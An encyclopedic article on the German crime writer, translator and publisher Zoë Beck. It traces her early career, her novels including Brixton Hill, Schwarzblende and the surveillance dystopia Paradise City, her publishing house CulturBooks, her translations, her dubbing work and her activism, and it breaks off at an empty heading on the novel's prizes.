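# Zoë Beck: German crime writer, translator and publisher

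## Studies, television and crime novels up to 2015

Zoë Beck, born in 1975, is a German crime writer, literary translator, publisher and dubbing director who lives in Berlin. Her best-known novel is *Paradise City*, a 2020 thriller set in a future Germany where algorithms steer most of daily life. It won first place in the German Crime Fiction Prize, the oldest German award for the genre. Suhrkamp's author page *Zoë Beck* lists foreign rights sales for the novel to Russia, Norway, Finland and Latvia, more than for any of her other books.

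### Education and television work

Beck, born Henrike Heiland, comes from Ehringshausen in Hesse. She played the piano from the age of three and won several competitions. She studied German and English literature at Giessen, Bonn and Durham on a scholarship from the German National Academic Foundation, which supports gifted students. Her master's thesis was on Elizabeth George, an American who sets her detective novels in England, a country Beck later wrote about too.

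She then worked as an editor and television producer for the Kirch Group, Leo Kirch's media company. *Zoë Beck*, a short biography in the online literary magazine Drunken Boat, describes the post as creative producer for international film productions. In 2004 she went freelance, and her first scripts were mostly for children. She worked on *In der Weihnachtsbäckerei* ("In the Christmas Bakery"), a film with the children's songwriter Rolf Zuckowski, for the public broadcaster ZDF. She also wrote episodes of the children's series *Tabaluga tivi* and *Nelly Net(t)*, and worked on *Kurze Pause*, the German version of a sitcom, for the Disney Channel. Writing dubbing scripts and directing dubbing became her second occupation alongside her books. From 2006 on she published mainly prose.

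### Henrike Heiland and Zoë Beck

Her first three novels, all crime paperbacks, came out within two years under the name Henrike Heiland from Bastei Lübbe, a publisher of popular fiction. She then changed her name to Zoë Beck, and her first novel under that name, *Wenn es dämmert* ("When Dusk Falls"), came out in 2008.

| Year | Novel | Name on the book | Publisher | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
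| 2006 | *Späte Rache* | Heiland | Bastei Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2007 | *Zum Töten nah* | Heiland | Bastei Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2007 | *Blutsünde* | Heiland | Bastei Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2008 | *Wenn es dämmert* | Beck | Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2010 | *Das alte Kind* | Beck | Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2010 | *Von wegen Traummann!* | Heiland | Heyne | novel |
| 2011 | *Der frühe Tod* | Beck | Bastei Lübbe | crime novel |
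| 2011 | *Für immer und ledig?* | Heiland | Heyne | novel |
| 2012 | *Edvard* | Beck | Baumhaus | novel for young readers |
| 2012 | *Das zerbrochene Fenster* | Beck | Bastei Lübbe | crime novel |
| 2013 | *Brixton Hill* | Beck | Heyne | thriller |
| 2015 | *Schwarzblende* | Beck | Heyne | thriller |

Beck continued to use her old name, Heiland, for some years. In 2010 and 2011 she published two novels under it that were not crime fiction; their titles, roughly "Dream Man? As If!" and "Forever and Single?", suggest romantic comedy. The anthologies *Endstation Ostsee* and *München blutrot*, both from 2009, contain one story under each name.

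*Edvard* is unlike the other Beck books, and its plot already centres on an online deception. Its hero, who is almost fifteen, wants to get close to a girl called Constanze. He invents a social media profile for a boy named Jason from Chicago, but loses control of the plan.

### The two main crime prizes

The two most important awards in German-language crime writing have different kinds of judges. Das Syndikat, an association of crime writers, has given the Glauser Prize every year since 1987. The prize is named after Friedrich Glauser, the Swiss author of the Sergeant Studer novels. The association has about 750 active members from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to BRF, the German-language broadcaster in Belgium. It presents the prizes at the Criminale, a festival and authors' congress held in a different town each year. Each category has its own small jury, and the award for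 best novel is worth 5,000 euros.

The German Crime Fiction Prize (Deutscher Krimipreis) has no such link to the profession. The Bochum crime archive has run it since 1985 with a jury of critics, literary scholars and booksellers. *Sichtbar unsichtbar* (Reimers 2020), a study of how visible women are as crime writers and crime critics, gives the fullest account of the voting. Reimers has sat on the jury since 2011 and been its spokesperson since 2018. In a secret ballot, each juror picks a first, second and third favourite from all the crime fiction published in the calendar year. There are three places for books written in German, whichever country the author comes from, and three for translations. The stated aim is to reward novels that give the genre new impetus through original content and literary skill.

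Until January 2019, the jury announced its results each January and dated the prize by the new year, although the books had been published the year before. A novel published in 2015 therefore competed for the 2016 prize. In December 2019 the jury moved the announcement to the end of the year, so *Paradise City*, published in 2020, won the 2020 prize.

Beck won her first major award, a Glauser Prize for short fiction, in 2010. Drunken Boat gives the category as "Best Crime Short Fiction", which is consistent with Reimers, who lists Zoran Drvenkar as that year's winner for best novel and Andreas Föhr for best debut. The winning story was probably one of the two she had published under the name Beck in 2009, "Das Haus im Lieper Winkel" and "Draußen." ("Outside"). She was nominated for a Glauser again in 2011.

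Beck won the Radio Bremen crime prize in 2014. The broadcaster has presented the award, worth 2,500 euros, since 2001. Reimers quotes its purpose as honouring "outstanding" crime authors, so it goes to a writer rather than a single title. More recently, when the Scottish novelist Val McDermid (2024) received it, the judges cited almost forty of her novels and the concerns that run through them. Beck's prize is best read in the same way, as recognition of her crime writing up to that point, although *Brixton Hill* had come out only weeks before the prize year began and must have been fresh in the jury's mind.

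### *Brixton Hill*

Heyne published *Brixton Hill* in December 2013, though the imprint of Suhrkamp's reissue gives 2014. The novel (Beck, reissued 2024) begins on 29 March 2013 on the fifteenth floor of an office tower near Canary Wharf, the financial district in London's former docks. Kimmy Rasmussen, who runs a small events agency there, is waiting for Emma Vine, known as Em, a star of the live-show business. The air conditioning fails, then the internet, the power and the lifts. The emergency exits lock, and smoke pours into the corridor.

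Kimmy's death results from all this, though no saboteur could have planned it in detail. About ten years earlier, someone released irritant gas in a Toronto club, and the panicking crowd trampled her. Disoriented by the smoke, she now believes that she is back in the club and that the window is at street level, so she breaks the glass with a fire extinguisher and jumps. Beck says at the outset that Kimmy had every reason to be happy, and adds that her confusion would probably have passed within ten minutes.

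The police arrest Em on suspicion of hacking the building's control systems. According to Suhrkamp's synopsis of *Brixton Hill*, a second attack targets Em, and she decides to hit back. Her first lead takes her to Brixton Hill in south London and to a man who has been stalking her for weeks. She links him to a crime involving a great deal of money, in which her family of bankers may have a part.

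The politics of the novel lie largely in its map of London. An early chapter runs through the changes to the docklands: twenty years before, hardly anyone who had not grown up there could imagine living there, and now the people who open offices think in millions and billions. From her window Kimmy looks down on old housing blocks and terraces that will be gone in a few years, along with their residents. When Em has to disappear, she goes to Brixton, a working-class district, and arrives in the middle of a celebration. Margaret Thatcher, the former prime minister, has just died. (She died on 8 April 2013, ten days after the date on the novel's first page.)

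Jörg Sundermeier reviewed the book for the weekly *Jungle World* in February 2014 under the headline *Hexen in Brixton*, which refers to the "witch" whose death Brixton is celebrating. Sundermeier (2014) found the plot overconstructed and thought the editors could have taken more care with some passages. He still called it a good thriller, tense to the last page, by an author who plainly knew the circles she described, and he particularly praised her for showing how strongly Thatcher's ideology still affected London. Both judgements seem fair given his summary of the plot, which combines a hacked skyscraper, a stalker, a bank fortune and a street party. Other critics also responded well. In the first three months of 2014, Beck was on the KrimiZEIT list, a monthly selection of ten crime novels by a panel of reviewers.

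### *Schwarzblende*

The next novel, *Schwarzblende* (Beck, 2015), takes its title from the film term for a fade to black. Its hero, Niall, makes documentaries. At the start he is on a bridge over the Thames, photographing the spot where a buried river once came out, when two men walk past with machetes. Nobody else pays attention. Niall follows them into a park and wonders whether to call the police, but decides that the machetes must be toys and he would only embarrass himself. He is already leaving when he hears screams.

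Niall has his phone in his hand to make the emergency call, but he taps the camera symbol instead, and this decision gives the book its subject. He tells two joggers to ring the police, and one of them asks why he doesn't do it himself. One of the attackers is also filming, and he coaches the other through the killing as if he were explaining a motorcycle repair. Afterwards they hold up the flag of the Islamic State, check that Niall has filmed everything, and order him to put the video on the internet.

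Beck gives Niall mixed motives. He has filmed predators killing before, though never from so close. He feels something like a duty to document, and he interviews the men because he reasons that they will leave the bystanders alone while they are talking to him. He also notices what a magnificent picture the bloodied hands and the black flag make. When he questions them, one says that he is from Palestine but speaks with a pure south London accent, a detail the killers would rather pass over. When the police arrive, they shoot the second man as he reaches for his phone. They tie Niall up, confiscate his phone and kick him on the way to the station.

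A client then offers Niall a documentary about the attack and he accepts, without knowing that someone has picked him for it "with cruel intent", according to the synopsis in Suhrkamp's *Fade to Black*. The publisher describes the theme as the synergy of terrorism and the media. The blurb of the English edition, on the book site Literal's page for *Fade to Black*, instead emphasises anger over England's part in the Middle East, British nationalism and Niall's treatment by the police. The opening chapters support both descriptions, since the murderers need a cameraman and the state's first response to the man who filmed them is to beat him. Auguste published the English paperback in June 2023, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's entry for *Fade To Black*.

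### A change of subject, and third place in 2016

With these two books Beck moved from Lübbe to Heyne. Bibliographies list them as thrillers and the earlier ones as crime novels, although Heyne's title page for *Schwarzblende* has only "Roman" (novel). Each opens with a violent death in front of a witness, whom the police promptly arrest. The witness, who is not a detective, has to find out why somebody chose them. The crime in both books relies on technology, a building's control system in one and a phone camera in the other. Both plots are also tied closely enough to current British politics that a reader could tell when they are set.

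Reviewers kept *Schwarzblende* on the KrimiZEIT list from March to June 2015. Reimers counted only ten female authors on the list that year, against 45 men. In January 2016 the novel came third among the German-language books in the German Crime Fiction Prize, in which 23 jurors voted, behind *Der namenlose Tag* by Friedrich Ani and *Havarie* by Merle Kröger. Suhrkamp's author page leaves out the rank and lists "German Crime Fiction Prize 2016 for Schwarzblende" in the same form as the entry for *Paradise City*, which came first.

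Ute Körner Literary Agent, which sells the Spanish and Portuguese rights, published the jury's reasons in English in its notice *Zoë Beck 2nd runner-up in the Deutscher Krimipreis 2016*. The jurors found the novel intelligent without showing off, topical without moralizing, and "remarkably un-German" because Beck wrote about a chaotic metropolis and did not retreat to the German countryside.

Beck had written for the regional crime market for years. As Heiland, she wrote stories for anthologies about murder in the Eifel hills, on Lake Starnberg and on the Tegernsee, some with titles such as "Leaving Lüdenscheid", "Bullets Over Bochum" and, for the island of Heligoland, "Hell-go-land".

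## CulturBooks, translation, dubbing and writers' organizations

Beck and Jan Karsten founded CulturBooks in Hamburg in 2013, more than two years before *Schwarzblende* took third place in the German Crime Fiction Prize. The company began as an e-book publisher and grew out of CulturMag, an online arts magazine whose crime section is called CrimeMag.

### From e-books to printed books

E-books suit a very small publisher because there is no printing, storage or returns to pay for, and a text too short for a printed book can still be worth selling. CulturBooks has used its digital editions to publish original work, keep out-of-print books available and take on licences from other independent publishers. E-books can also make earlier stories available again, as Beck's own collection, *Ein zufriedener Mann* ("A Contented Man"), did when CulturBooks published it in July 2014. Its title story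 had appeared in 2011 in *Berlin blutrot*, an anthology of crime stories set in Berlin, and the collection reissued it under her own name.

Her digital work brought her some attention in 2014, when she won the Virenschleuder prize (literally "virus spreader"), a Frankfurt Book Fair marketing award, in the personalities category. The online magazine Edition F also included her in its list of 25 women for the digital future. From September 2013 to August 2014 she wrote a column for *LiteraturEN*, a programme on the public radio station SWR2 whose columnist changes each year. She later reviewed books for the station.

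CulturBooks was printing books by 2018. That year it published an expanded and revised print edition of *Von der Notwendigkeit, den Weltraum zu ordnen*, a story collection by the British writer Pippa Goldschmidt that had appeared digitally in 2014. The house probably moved into print to sell through bookshops. In its autumn catalogue, *Herbst 2026* (2026), Beck and Karsten address booksellers as colleagues and list a sales representative for each region, a distributor and three wholesalers, none of which would help sell downloads. Several of the books are hardcovers with ribbon markers, and the first edition of one has coloured page edges.

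### The list and its prizes

Most of the authors are from abroad, including Bora Chung from South Korea, Nona Fernández from Chile and Patricia Evangelista from the Philippines. The publishing house describes its main interest as global literature about migration, the loss of a home and the search for an identity between cultures. It justifies this focus partly on political grounds, arguing that widening one's view and telling each other stories helps when nationalism is growing in many places.

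The autumn 2026 list has four new books. *Die Waters*, by the New Zealander Carl Nixon, follows a family over four decades after the father sells the family land and loses the money in a building project. Dima Alzayat, who was born in Damascus and grew up in California, writes about Arab American lives in *Alligator*. Its title story reconstructs a historical lynching from prose, letters and fragments. *Prag Noir* contains stories by fourteen Czech writers and is timed for the Frankfurt Book Fair, where Czechia is the guest country. Frank Göhre, a crime writer who has also edited the works of Friedrich Glauser, looks back on the books that shaped him. He is the only German author on the list.

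The founders do much of the work themselves. The catalogue lists both of them for the programme, editing, sales and readings, with one colleague for the press and another for production. Karsten translated the Nixon and Alzayat books. Beck's translation of *Sister Snake*, by Amanda Lee Koe, a novelist from Singapore who lives in New York, came out in April 2026. The novel moves the Chinese legend of the White Snake to the present day. It follows two sisters who used to be snakes, one married to a powerful politician in Singapore and the other getting by in New York.

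Beck and Karsten were to receive the 20,000-euro publisher's prize of the Karl-Heinz Zillmer Foundation at the Literaturhaus in Hamburg on 11 November, according to Aussiedlerbote's *CulturBooks-Founder receives publisher prize of 20,000 Euro*. The year must be 2024, since the foundation awards the prize every two years and Hamburg Kreativ Gesellschaft's *K.-H. Zillmer Publisher's Prize* gives 2026 as the probable date of the next ceremony. The prize rewards courageous decisions and personal commitment to literature, and it is worth considerably more than the crime prizes described above.

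German Stories' *CulturBooks*, a profile for readers abroad, also lists the 2021 Hotlist Prize for the best book from an independent publisher and three German Publishing Prizes. The federal government's commissioner for culture awards the Publishing Prizes, and Deutscher Verlagspreis (2024), the official announcement of that year's winners, names CulturBooks in a category that carries prize money. An earlier award was worth 24,000 euros. CulturBooks advertises sales of more than 8,000 copies, hardcover and paperback together, for Nixon's previous novel, *Kerbholz*.

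### Translations from English

Beck's first translation, in 2008, was a book of activities for fathers and children, for her then publisher Bastei Lübbe. She began translating fiction in the year she founded CulturBooks, and has since translated for both CulturBooks and other publishers.

| Year | Author | German title | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Pippa Goldschmidt | *Der südlichste Punkt* | CulturBooks |
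| 2014 | Pippa Goldschmidt | *Von der Notwendigkeit, den Weltraum zu ordnen* | CulturBooks |
| 2015 | Pippa Goldschmidt | *Weiter als der Himmel* | Weidle |
| 2016 | James Grady | *Die letzten Tage des Condor* | Suhrkamp |
| 2016 | Amanda Lee Koe | *Ministerium für öffentliche Erregung* | CulturBooks |
| 2017 | Karan Mahajan | *In Gesellschaft kleiner Bomben* | CulturBooks |
| 2017 | Gerald Seymour | *Vagabond* (with Andrea O'Brien) | Suhrkamp |
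| 2018 | Denise Mina | *Blut, Salz, Wasser* | Argument (Ariadne) |
| 2018 | Helen Oyeyemi | *Was du nicht hast, das brauchst du nicht* | CulturBooks |
| 2019 | Lesley Nneka Arimah | *Was es bedeutet, wenn ein Mann aus dem Himmel fällt* | CulturBooks |
| 2019 | Sally Rooney | *Gespräche mit Freunden* | Luchterhand |
| 2019 | Denise Mina | *Klare Sache* | Argument (Ariadne) |
| 2020 | Sally Rooney | *Normale Menschen* | Luchterhand |
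| 2020 | Camilla Grudova | *Das Alphabet der Puppen* | CulturBooks |
| 2021 | Ling Ma | *New York Ghost* | CulturBooks |
| 2021 | Sally Rooney | *Schöne Welt, wo bist du* | Ullstein |

For other publishers, Beck has mostly translated thrillers and crime novels, along with three novels by the Irish writer Sally Rooney, who was already famous in English. Beck remained Rooney's translator when Rooney moved from Luchterhand to Ullstein for her third novel. The CulturBooks titles in the table are riskier. They include story collections by Koe, Oyeyemi, Arimah, Grudova and Goldschmidt, and story collections usually sell less well than novels.

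Beck has since translated two more books by Koe for CulturBooks, *Die letzten Strahlen eines Sterns* and then *Sister Snake*. The first is a novel about the German actress Marlene Dietrich, the German director Leni Riefenstahl and the actress Anna May Wong.

The titles give some idea of how freely Beck translates, at least at CulturBooks, where she is also the publisher. Elsewhere the publisher normally has the last word on a title. The German title of Koe's first book, *Ministry of Moral Panic*, keeps the ministry but replaces "moral panic" with *öffentliche Erregung*, or public agitation. The literal equivalent, *moralische Panik*, sounds like sociology. *Erregung* also means sexual arousal, and the phrase recalls *Erregung öffentlichen Ärgernisses*, the offence of causing a public nuisance by sexual acts, so the German title adds a sexual joke in official language.

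In German, Oyeyemi's *What Is Not Yours Is Not Yours* became "What you don't have, you don't need", which sounds like folk wisdom and is much less stern about property than the original. The title of Ling Ma's *Severance*, about an office worker in New York during a deadly epidemic, means both a pay-off and a cutting of ties. German has no word with both meanings, so the German edition is named after the heroine's photo blog, NY Ghost. The title of Rooney's third novel, *Beautiful World, Where Are You*, is a translation of a line by Friedrich Schiller, and the German edition uses Schiller's words.

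Two of Beck's translations for CulturBooks were nominated for awards. Her translation of Koe's debut, *Ministerium für öffentliche Erregung*, appeared in 2016 and, according to CulturBooks, was shortlisted for the International Literature Award in 2017. The Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, and the foundation Elementarteilchen give this award to a work of contemporary fiction in German translation. In 2019 Beck was nominated for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize, a German science fiction award, in the best translation category for Goldschmidt's *Von der Notwendigkeit, den Weltraum zu ordnen*. The e-book had come out five years earlier but the printed edition only one year earlier, so going into print had probably helped.

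Beck also reads the German text aloud at events when English-speaking authors tour Germany. She has done this for Mina, Nixon, Louise Welsh and Val McDermid.

### Dubbing

German broadcasters and streaming services dub most foreign films and series. A translator first makes a plain translation of the script. A dialogue writer then turns it into lines that a voice actor can speak in the time available. If the actor on screen closes their lips for an *m*, *b* or *p*, the German line should ideally have one of these sounds at the same point. The line also has to suit the actor's gestures and sound natural.

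The dubbing director takes over in the studio. Voice actors often record alone and in short passages, without having seen the whole episode, so the director has to tell them what has just happened, who they are talking to and how loudly to speak. The director then decides whether a take matches the lip movements and the mood of the scene. If a line doesn't work, it has to be changed on the spot.

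Beck has done both jobs. *Drunken Boat* lists editor as a third and dates the start of her dubbing work to 2004. Her credits include *Orange Is the New Black*, *The Terror*, *Dietland*, *The Mist*, *Fear the Walking Dead*, *Followers* and the German-Romanian series *Hackerville*.

Such series raise a problem that Beck also meets in novels. English has only one "you", while German speakers must choose between the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*. On a Royal Navy ship the choice usually follows rank, but the dialogue writer has to decide whether two officers who expect to die together would still say *Sie*. In a prison the choice can show who is afraid of whom. A translator of novels can use a whole paragraph to prepare a change of pronoun, but a dialogue writer has only a second or two, and the pronoun has to fit the actor's lip movements. The characters in *Hackerville* also switch between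 languages, and a dub can easily erase the difference.

She was probably still directing in 2023. *Laura Sophia Landauer*, a voice actor's entry in the Berlin Brandenburg Film Commission's database, lists Beck's name beside the dubbing of a production called *Wonder*, where neighbouring entries appear to give the director.

### Organizations and campaigns

Much of Beck's unpaid work concerns the position of women in publishing. She co-founded Herland, a feminist writers' network that was online by February 2016. It shares its name with Charlotte Perkins Gilman's 1915 novel about a country without men. Reimers's count of the 2015 KrimiZEIT list shows that male crime writers had little difficulty getting noticed at the time.

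In 2018 the Mörderische Schwestern ("Murderous Sisters"), an association that promotes crime writing by women, gave Beck its Goldene Auguste for her services to the field. These already included translating Mina for Ariadne, a crime series that Argument started in 1988 to counter male dominance in the book world. Beck also took part in a discussion on women in publishing at the Book Arsenal festival in Kyiv.

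Beck also helped to start Verlage gegen Rechts ("Publishers against the Right"), an alliance that opposes far-right publishers and their presence at book fairs. It was active at the Frankfurt fair in October 2017. For the Leipzig Book Fair in 2018 and 2019, she organized a series of events to counter the far right, called *Die Gedanken sind bunt* ("Thoughts are colourful"). The title alters "Thoughts are free", a line from a well-known German folk song, and *bunt* is the usual word on banners in favour of a diverse society. CulturBooks also opposes nationalism through its choice of authors.

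Beck joined the jury of the Kurt Tucholsky Prize in 2018. The Kurt Tucholsky Society awards the prize for politically committed writing in the tradition of Tucholsky, a satirist and journalist who attacked militarism and the courts in the Weimar Republic. In 2020 Beck was a member of the PEN Centre Germany, part of the international writers' association that defends freedom of expression and supports persecuted authors.

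In early 2022 she was on the board of Litprom, a Frankfurt association that promotes literature from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world in German translation. The connection is relevant to CulturBooks' publicity because the line "Global literature at its best", which German Stories quotes in praise of the publisher, comes from Anita Djafari of Litprom.

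## The near-future novels: Die Lieferantin, Paradise City and Memoria

Beck first wrote about the future in *Die Lieferantin* ("The Supplier"), published in June 2017, three years before *Paradise City*. It was her first novel for Suhrkamp. Like her thrillers of 2013 and 2015, it takes place in London, but a few years in the future.

### *Die Lieferantin*

The supplier is Ellie Johnson, who runs an illegal start-up. Customers order high-quality drugs through an app she developed, and drones deliver them. According to Suhrkamp's page on *The Supplier*, the service is anonymous, secure and perfectly organized, so London's criminals see it as a threat and put a bounty on her head. A dealer's body floats down the Thames, a protection racketeer disappears, and Ellie is sure she is in danger too.

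Little of the technology in *Die Lieferantin* was new. Amazon had made its first drone delivery to a customer in England in December 2016, six months before the novel came out. The politics were more speculative, since Britain did not leave the European Union until 2020. Martin Schöne, of the television programme *Kulturzeit*, called the book a post-Brexit thriller about a country in danger of breaking apart.

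Critics put the novel on the Krimibestenliste, the successor to the KrimiZEIT list, in July and August 2017. Joachim Schneider of the *Badische Zeitung* thought it a candidate for the German Crime Fiction Prize. It didn't win a place, but Beck's next novel won first prize.

Beck used delivery drones again in *Paradise City*, where the state chooses the medicine and knows the patient's blood values. In *Die Lieferantin*, Ellie's customers choose their own drugs and remain anonymous to her.

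### Germany in *Paradise City*

Suhrkamp published *Paradise City* as a paperback on 22 June 2020. In the novel's Germany, the sea has flooded the coasts and deserted towns are returning to nature. Berlin is only a backdrop for tourists. Frankfurt, now the seat of government, has merged with the rest of the Rhine-Main area into one megacity, and algorithms control almost all of daily life, according to Suhrkamp's synopsis. Pandemics and climate disasters have reduced the population. Beck put the fall at 40 to 50 per cent in an interview with Sabine Schmidt for *Suspense*, a feature for the 2020 Frankfurt Book Fair.

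The city seems to reach a long way north. Liina, the heroine, lives with her parents on the ninth floor of a tower block in Lahnstadt, in reality a small town about sixty kilometres from Frankfurt, in the same district as Beck's native Ehringshausen. Liina has applied for a flat of her own and is still waiting for permission.

*Paradise City* (Beck 2020) opens far from there, in the Uckermark, a rural region north-east of Berlin. The temperature is between 33 and 35 degrees, cooler than in the city. Liina rides an electric vehicle through a forest with wolves and blue-green parrots, on a road nobody has used for a week. The village she is looking for no longer has a name sign. Only three inhabitants remain, and the government is pressing them to resettle.

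*Dystopia as a mirror to society* (Karško, 2021), a short recommendation by a literary scholar at the University of Basel, places the story a hundred years ahead, but the opening chapters suggest a much earlier date. Air conditioning has been illegal for years, but Liina, who is in her early thirties, dimly remembers it from childhood. In Frankfurt an old man tells a younger one that stations used to announce a suicide as "personal injury", a phrase that German train passengers knew well in 2020.

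### Liina's investigation

Accounts of the plot disagree on two details that the German text settles. The heroine is named Liina, although Suhrkamp's English synopsis calls her Lina. The story she has to check is about one jackal, which is said to have torn a woman to pieces. Suhrkamp mentions several jackals, while Justus Sartorius mentions hyenas in his July 2026 review, *Abgründe des Gesundheitswesens* ("Abysses of the Health System"), perhaps because one of the animals in the photographs Liina shows the witness is a hyena.

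Liina is a researcher for Gallus, an agency that checks reports from state sources. State news agencies dominate the media. Officials accuse the few independent journalists of not being independent, because they live on private donations, some from abroad. Most people don't seem to care whether a report is true. Those who still keep to the facts and contradict the state media ironically call themselves the *Wahrheitspresse* ("truth press"), a reversal of *Lügenpresse* ("lying press"), a slogan that far-right demonstrators in Germany shout at reporters.

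Nobody willingly talks to the truth press, so Liina poses as a zoologist called Karin Müller and films with a camera in her sunglasses. The witness, Igor, has become the most famous man in the Uckermark. When she asks him to pick out the jackal from her photographs, he confidently points to a scruffy fox.

Liina had expected something like this. Earlier that year, the agriculture ministry blamed wild boar for ruining a harvest near Munich, when the real cause was the ministry's own poor irrigation. A bear was blamed for killing chickens that had died because a farm ignored hygiene rules. She suspects that the government wants an excuse to cut an animal protection programme, or that the gun lobby is involved. The doctor who was on call that night at first refuses to tell her anything, then whispers at the door that the dead woman does not exist.

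While Liina is away, her boss and lover, Yassin Schiller, falls in front of an underground train. The news reports only a terrible accident, because officially nobody in this country commits suicide. Özlem Gerlach, who founded Gallus with Yassin, has obtained four recordings of the fall and watches them with Liina. At least three people on the platform, two of them right beside Yassin, are using illegal devices that blur their faces to defeat recognition software. Liina finds the first clue when she notices that the two blurred patches next to Yassin are smooth and silvery while the third is coarse, so those two must come from a different technology from the third.

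Yassin was working on a big story but told neither woman what it was. The only person likely to know is Kaya Erden, a sixty-year-old reporter who left journalism after exposing a scandal over the harbour at Schierstein and receiving threats. Schierstein is a real district of Wiesbaden, and Beck may have got to know it through the city's crime-writing fellowship, which she won for 2019. A young colleague also working on the story is murdered, and Liina takes it over.

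### How KOS treats a resident

The story leads to KOS, the state health system. Residents of Frankfurt first encounter KOS through the Smartcase, a device like a smartphone. According to Sartorius, it monitors all of a person's movements and activities, and even their urine and blood values. It would be hard to leave at home, since Liina uses hers to make calls, take notes, watch her recordings and open the front door. There is also a health chip, and a display in a doctor's waiting room explains why people should have one implanted.

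An AI then evaluates the data. The resident doesn't have to feel ill or ask for help. Beck told Schmidt that the app gives people instructions on how to behave, and that the data it transfers can lead to a delivery of medicine or a summons to the doctor. Drones bring the medicine.

The system improves people's lives, as Sartorius acknowledges, but it takes away their right to decide about their own bodies. Beck gave Schmidt two everyday examples: nobody can skip work for a day, presumably because the readings would show that they were well, and people who are ill can't choose how to deal with it, even when they are no danger to anyone else.

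In the most serious case, doctors regularly carry out abortions against the woman's will. Sartorius doesn't give the criteria, but Beck said in the interview that it is difficult to determine when a life is no longer worth living, which suggests that the system targets pregnancies where illness or disability is expected.

Some people are outside the system. Sartorius quotes a line from the novel in which "the Parallels" is the name for people who did not want to belong, and he asks whether "want" is the right word. Karško describes them as people with impairments or chronic diseases whom the government has pushed to the edge of the city, without infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible if the line repeats what people in the city say about the Parallels. Karško also writes that everyone in Frankfurt is in perfect health. If so, that is partly because the city has excluded people who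 are ill or impaired.

Liina has a scar between her breasts, takes drugs to suppress her immune system and has to watch her pulse, which suggests she has had a heart transplant. She is chronically ill by any ordinary definition, yet she lives in the city with her family, and her mother is a data architect.

Care in the countryside still depends on people. Dr Ortlepp, whom Liina questions, is the only doctor on call for a huge area. Patients contact her and stream their symptoms to her screen, and she decides whether to give advice, prescribe something, call them in or send a paramedic. When Ortlepp asks too many questions about Liina's own health, Liina puts her off by saying that everyone is so well looked after nowadays. Ortlepp's face changes slightly, and Liina concludes that the doctor is more critical of the system than she admits.

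### Who controls the system

Liina first suspects a large-scale trade in health data. According to Suhrkamp's synopsis, she then discovers that someone close to her, unnamed in the synopsis, has the power of life and death over almost everyone in the country, and that this power is getting out of control. Sartorius likewise writes that Liina uncovers the hidden cruelties of the city's elites, and that she and the people around her are more deeply involved than she first thought.

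The main fault therefore lies with people. KOS makes the crime possible, since no individual could have such power over a whole population without its data and AI, but a human being holds the decisive power. Karško gives the technology a larger role, describing the end as a struggle with the technological system. Suhrkamp's phrase about a loss of control gives that reading some support, but the reading fits less well with the opening, where ministers need no algorithm to invent animal attacks that cover up their own failures.

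Technology in the novel also helps the other side. Liina exposes Igor with a hidden camera, and Ethan, the video specialist at Gallus, checks that the recordings of Yassin's fall are not deepfakes. The devices that blur faces may belong to murderers, but activists also use them to protest against facial recognition.

### Beck on the pandemic and the Corona app

*Paradise City* came out six days after Germany released its official Corona-Warn-App, which told users about contact with infected people. Many readers must have taken the novel for a comment on current events. Beck told Schmidt that she had not been thinking of the Covid-19 pandemic when she developed the story. She had imagined an epidemic of multi-resistant bacteria or some form of flu virus. The experts she consulted had repeatedly told her that a new virus outbreak was due.

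Schmidt asked Beck why she was critical of the app in her novel but not of the real Corona app. Beck answered that the Corona app was entirely voluntary and reported no personal information, whereas the one in her novel monitors the body and has consequences for the user. She objected to surveillance and compulsion, but not to digital health measures in general.

Asked about her heroine's future, Beck said she had mainly wanted to show what happens when people ignore facts and independent reporting no longer plays a role. She added that in this world scientific research stays secret and nobody seems to care. This may be why the book begins with an absurd story about a jackal, long before the reader learns much about KOS. If people don't mind being lied to about wild animals, they are unlikely to find out what their health system does.

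### Reviews

Suhrkamp, Beck's publisher, quotes only favourable reviews, but some make specific points. Katharina Granzin, in the *taz*, admired how Beck conveys the history of this future through casual allusions scattered across the text. Peter Körte of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* praised her for knowing which details are necessary and which technical terms to avoid. In the same newspaper, Katrin Doerksen compared her spare language to tilt-shift photography, which makes real skyscrapers look like models. Karško liked how consistently Beck follows something already visible in the present to its logical conclusion.

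Sartorius is much less convinced. He thinks Beck wastes the promising premise of *Paradise City*. His review appeared in *All Krimis Are Political* (2026), the crime fiction issue of the online review magazine kritisch-lesen.de. According to the issue's editorial, most crime novels end in a reconciliation that restores order, which raises the question of whose lives that order protects.

He first objects that the dystopia has no grey areas, writing that anyone with halfway liberal views would reject this world from the first page. He prefers authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin and Dietmar Dath, who break down the strict opposition between utopia and dystopia.

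This is too harsh on the opening. The first page describes a forest full of birdsong, and the system's advantages soon become clear. Dr Ortlepp's assistant is just over fifty but looks younger and healthier than the three village men, who are about thirty. Liina would probably be dead without advanced medicine. Sartorius himself notes that the city is prosperous and that relations between the sexes seem to have improved. But a state that forces women to have abortions makes the choice easy for the reader. Sartorius is right that a KOS that gave the same care without such crimes would have been harder to reject.

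He also finds the language conventional, the dialogue monotonous and the structure needlessly confusing. Some chapters have numbers and others the names of characters, but the style hardly changes between them, and the character chapters rarely advance the plot. He complains that large parts of the book set up the scenario, which is almost the opposite of Granzin's view. The first chapter supports both views. The ban on air conditioning comes up because there is a fan in the waiting room, but a whole paragraph, which Sartorius quotes from, explains the media system directly.

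His most serious criticism is that the ending is very private and turns the obscurity of the whole system into a matter of Liina's personal relationships. Suhrkamp's synopsis supports him, since the power belongs to someone close to her. The second chapter already prepares for this, because Liina agrees to investigate for Yassin's sake. The political drawback is that readers who have a single culprit may forget the ministries, doctors and programmers a system like KOS would need. The advantage is that it is easier to believe in the good intentions of a person close to the heroine than in those of an anonymous minister. Marlen Hobrack hints at this in *der Freitag* when she writes that evil in this novel is "rooted in good".

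Finally, Sartorius regrets that Beck did nothing with the distrust of the state that spread during the pandemic. He refers to *Gekränkte Freiheit* ("Offended Freedom"), a 2022 book by Carolin Amlinger and Oliver Nachtwey about people who regard any government action as an attack on their personal freedom. His point fits how the novel reads in 2026, when a story about a murderous health authority can easily confirm such suspicions, but it is less fair as a criticism of Beck. She had finished the book before most of the protests against the pandemic measures, and by the autumn she was publicly explaining how her app differed from the real one.

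### Prizes for *Paradise City*

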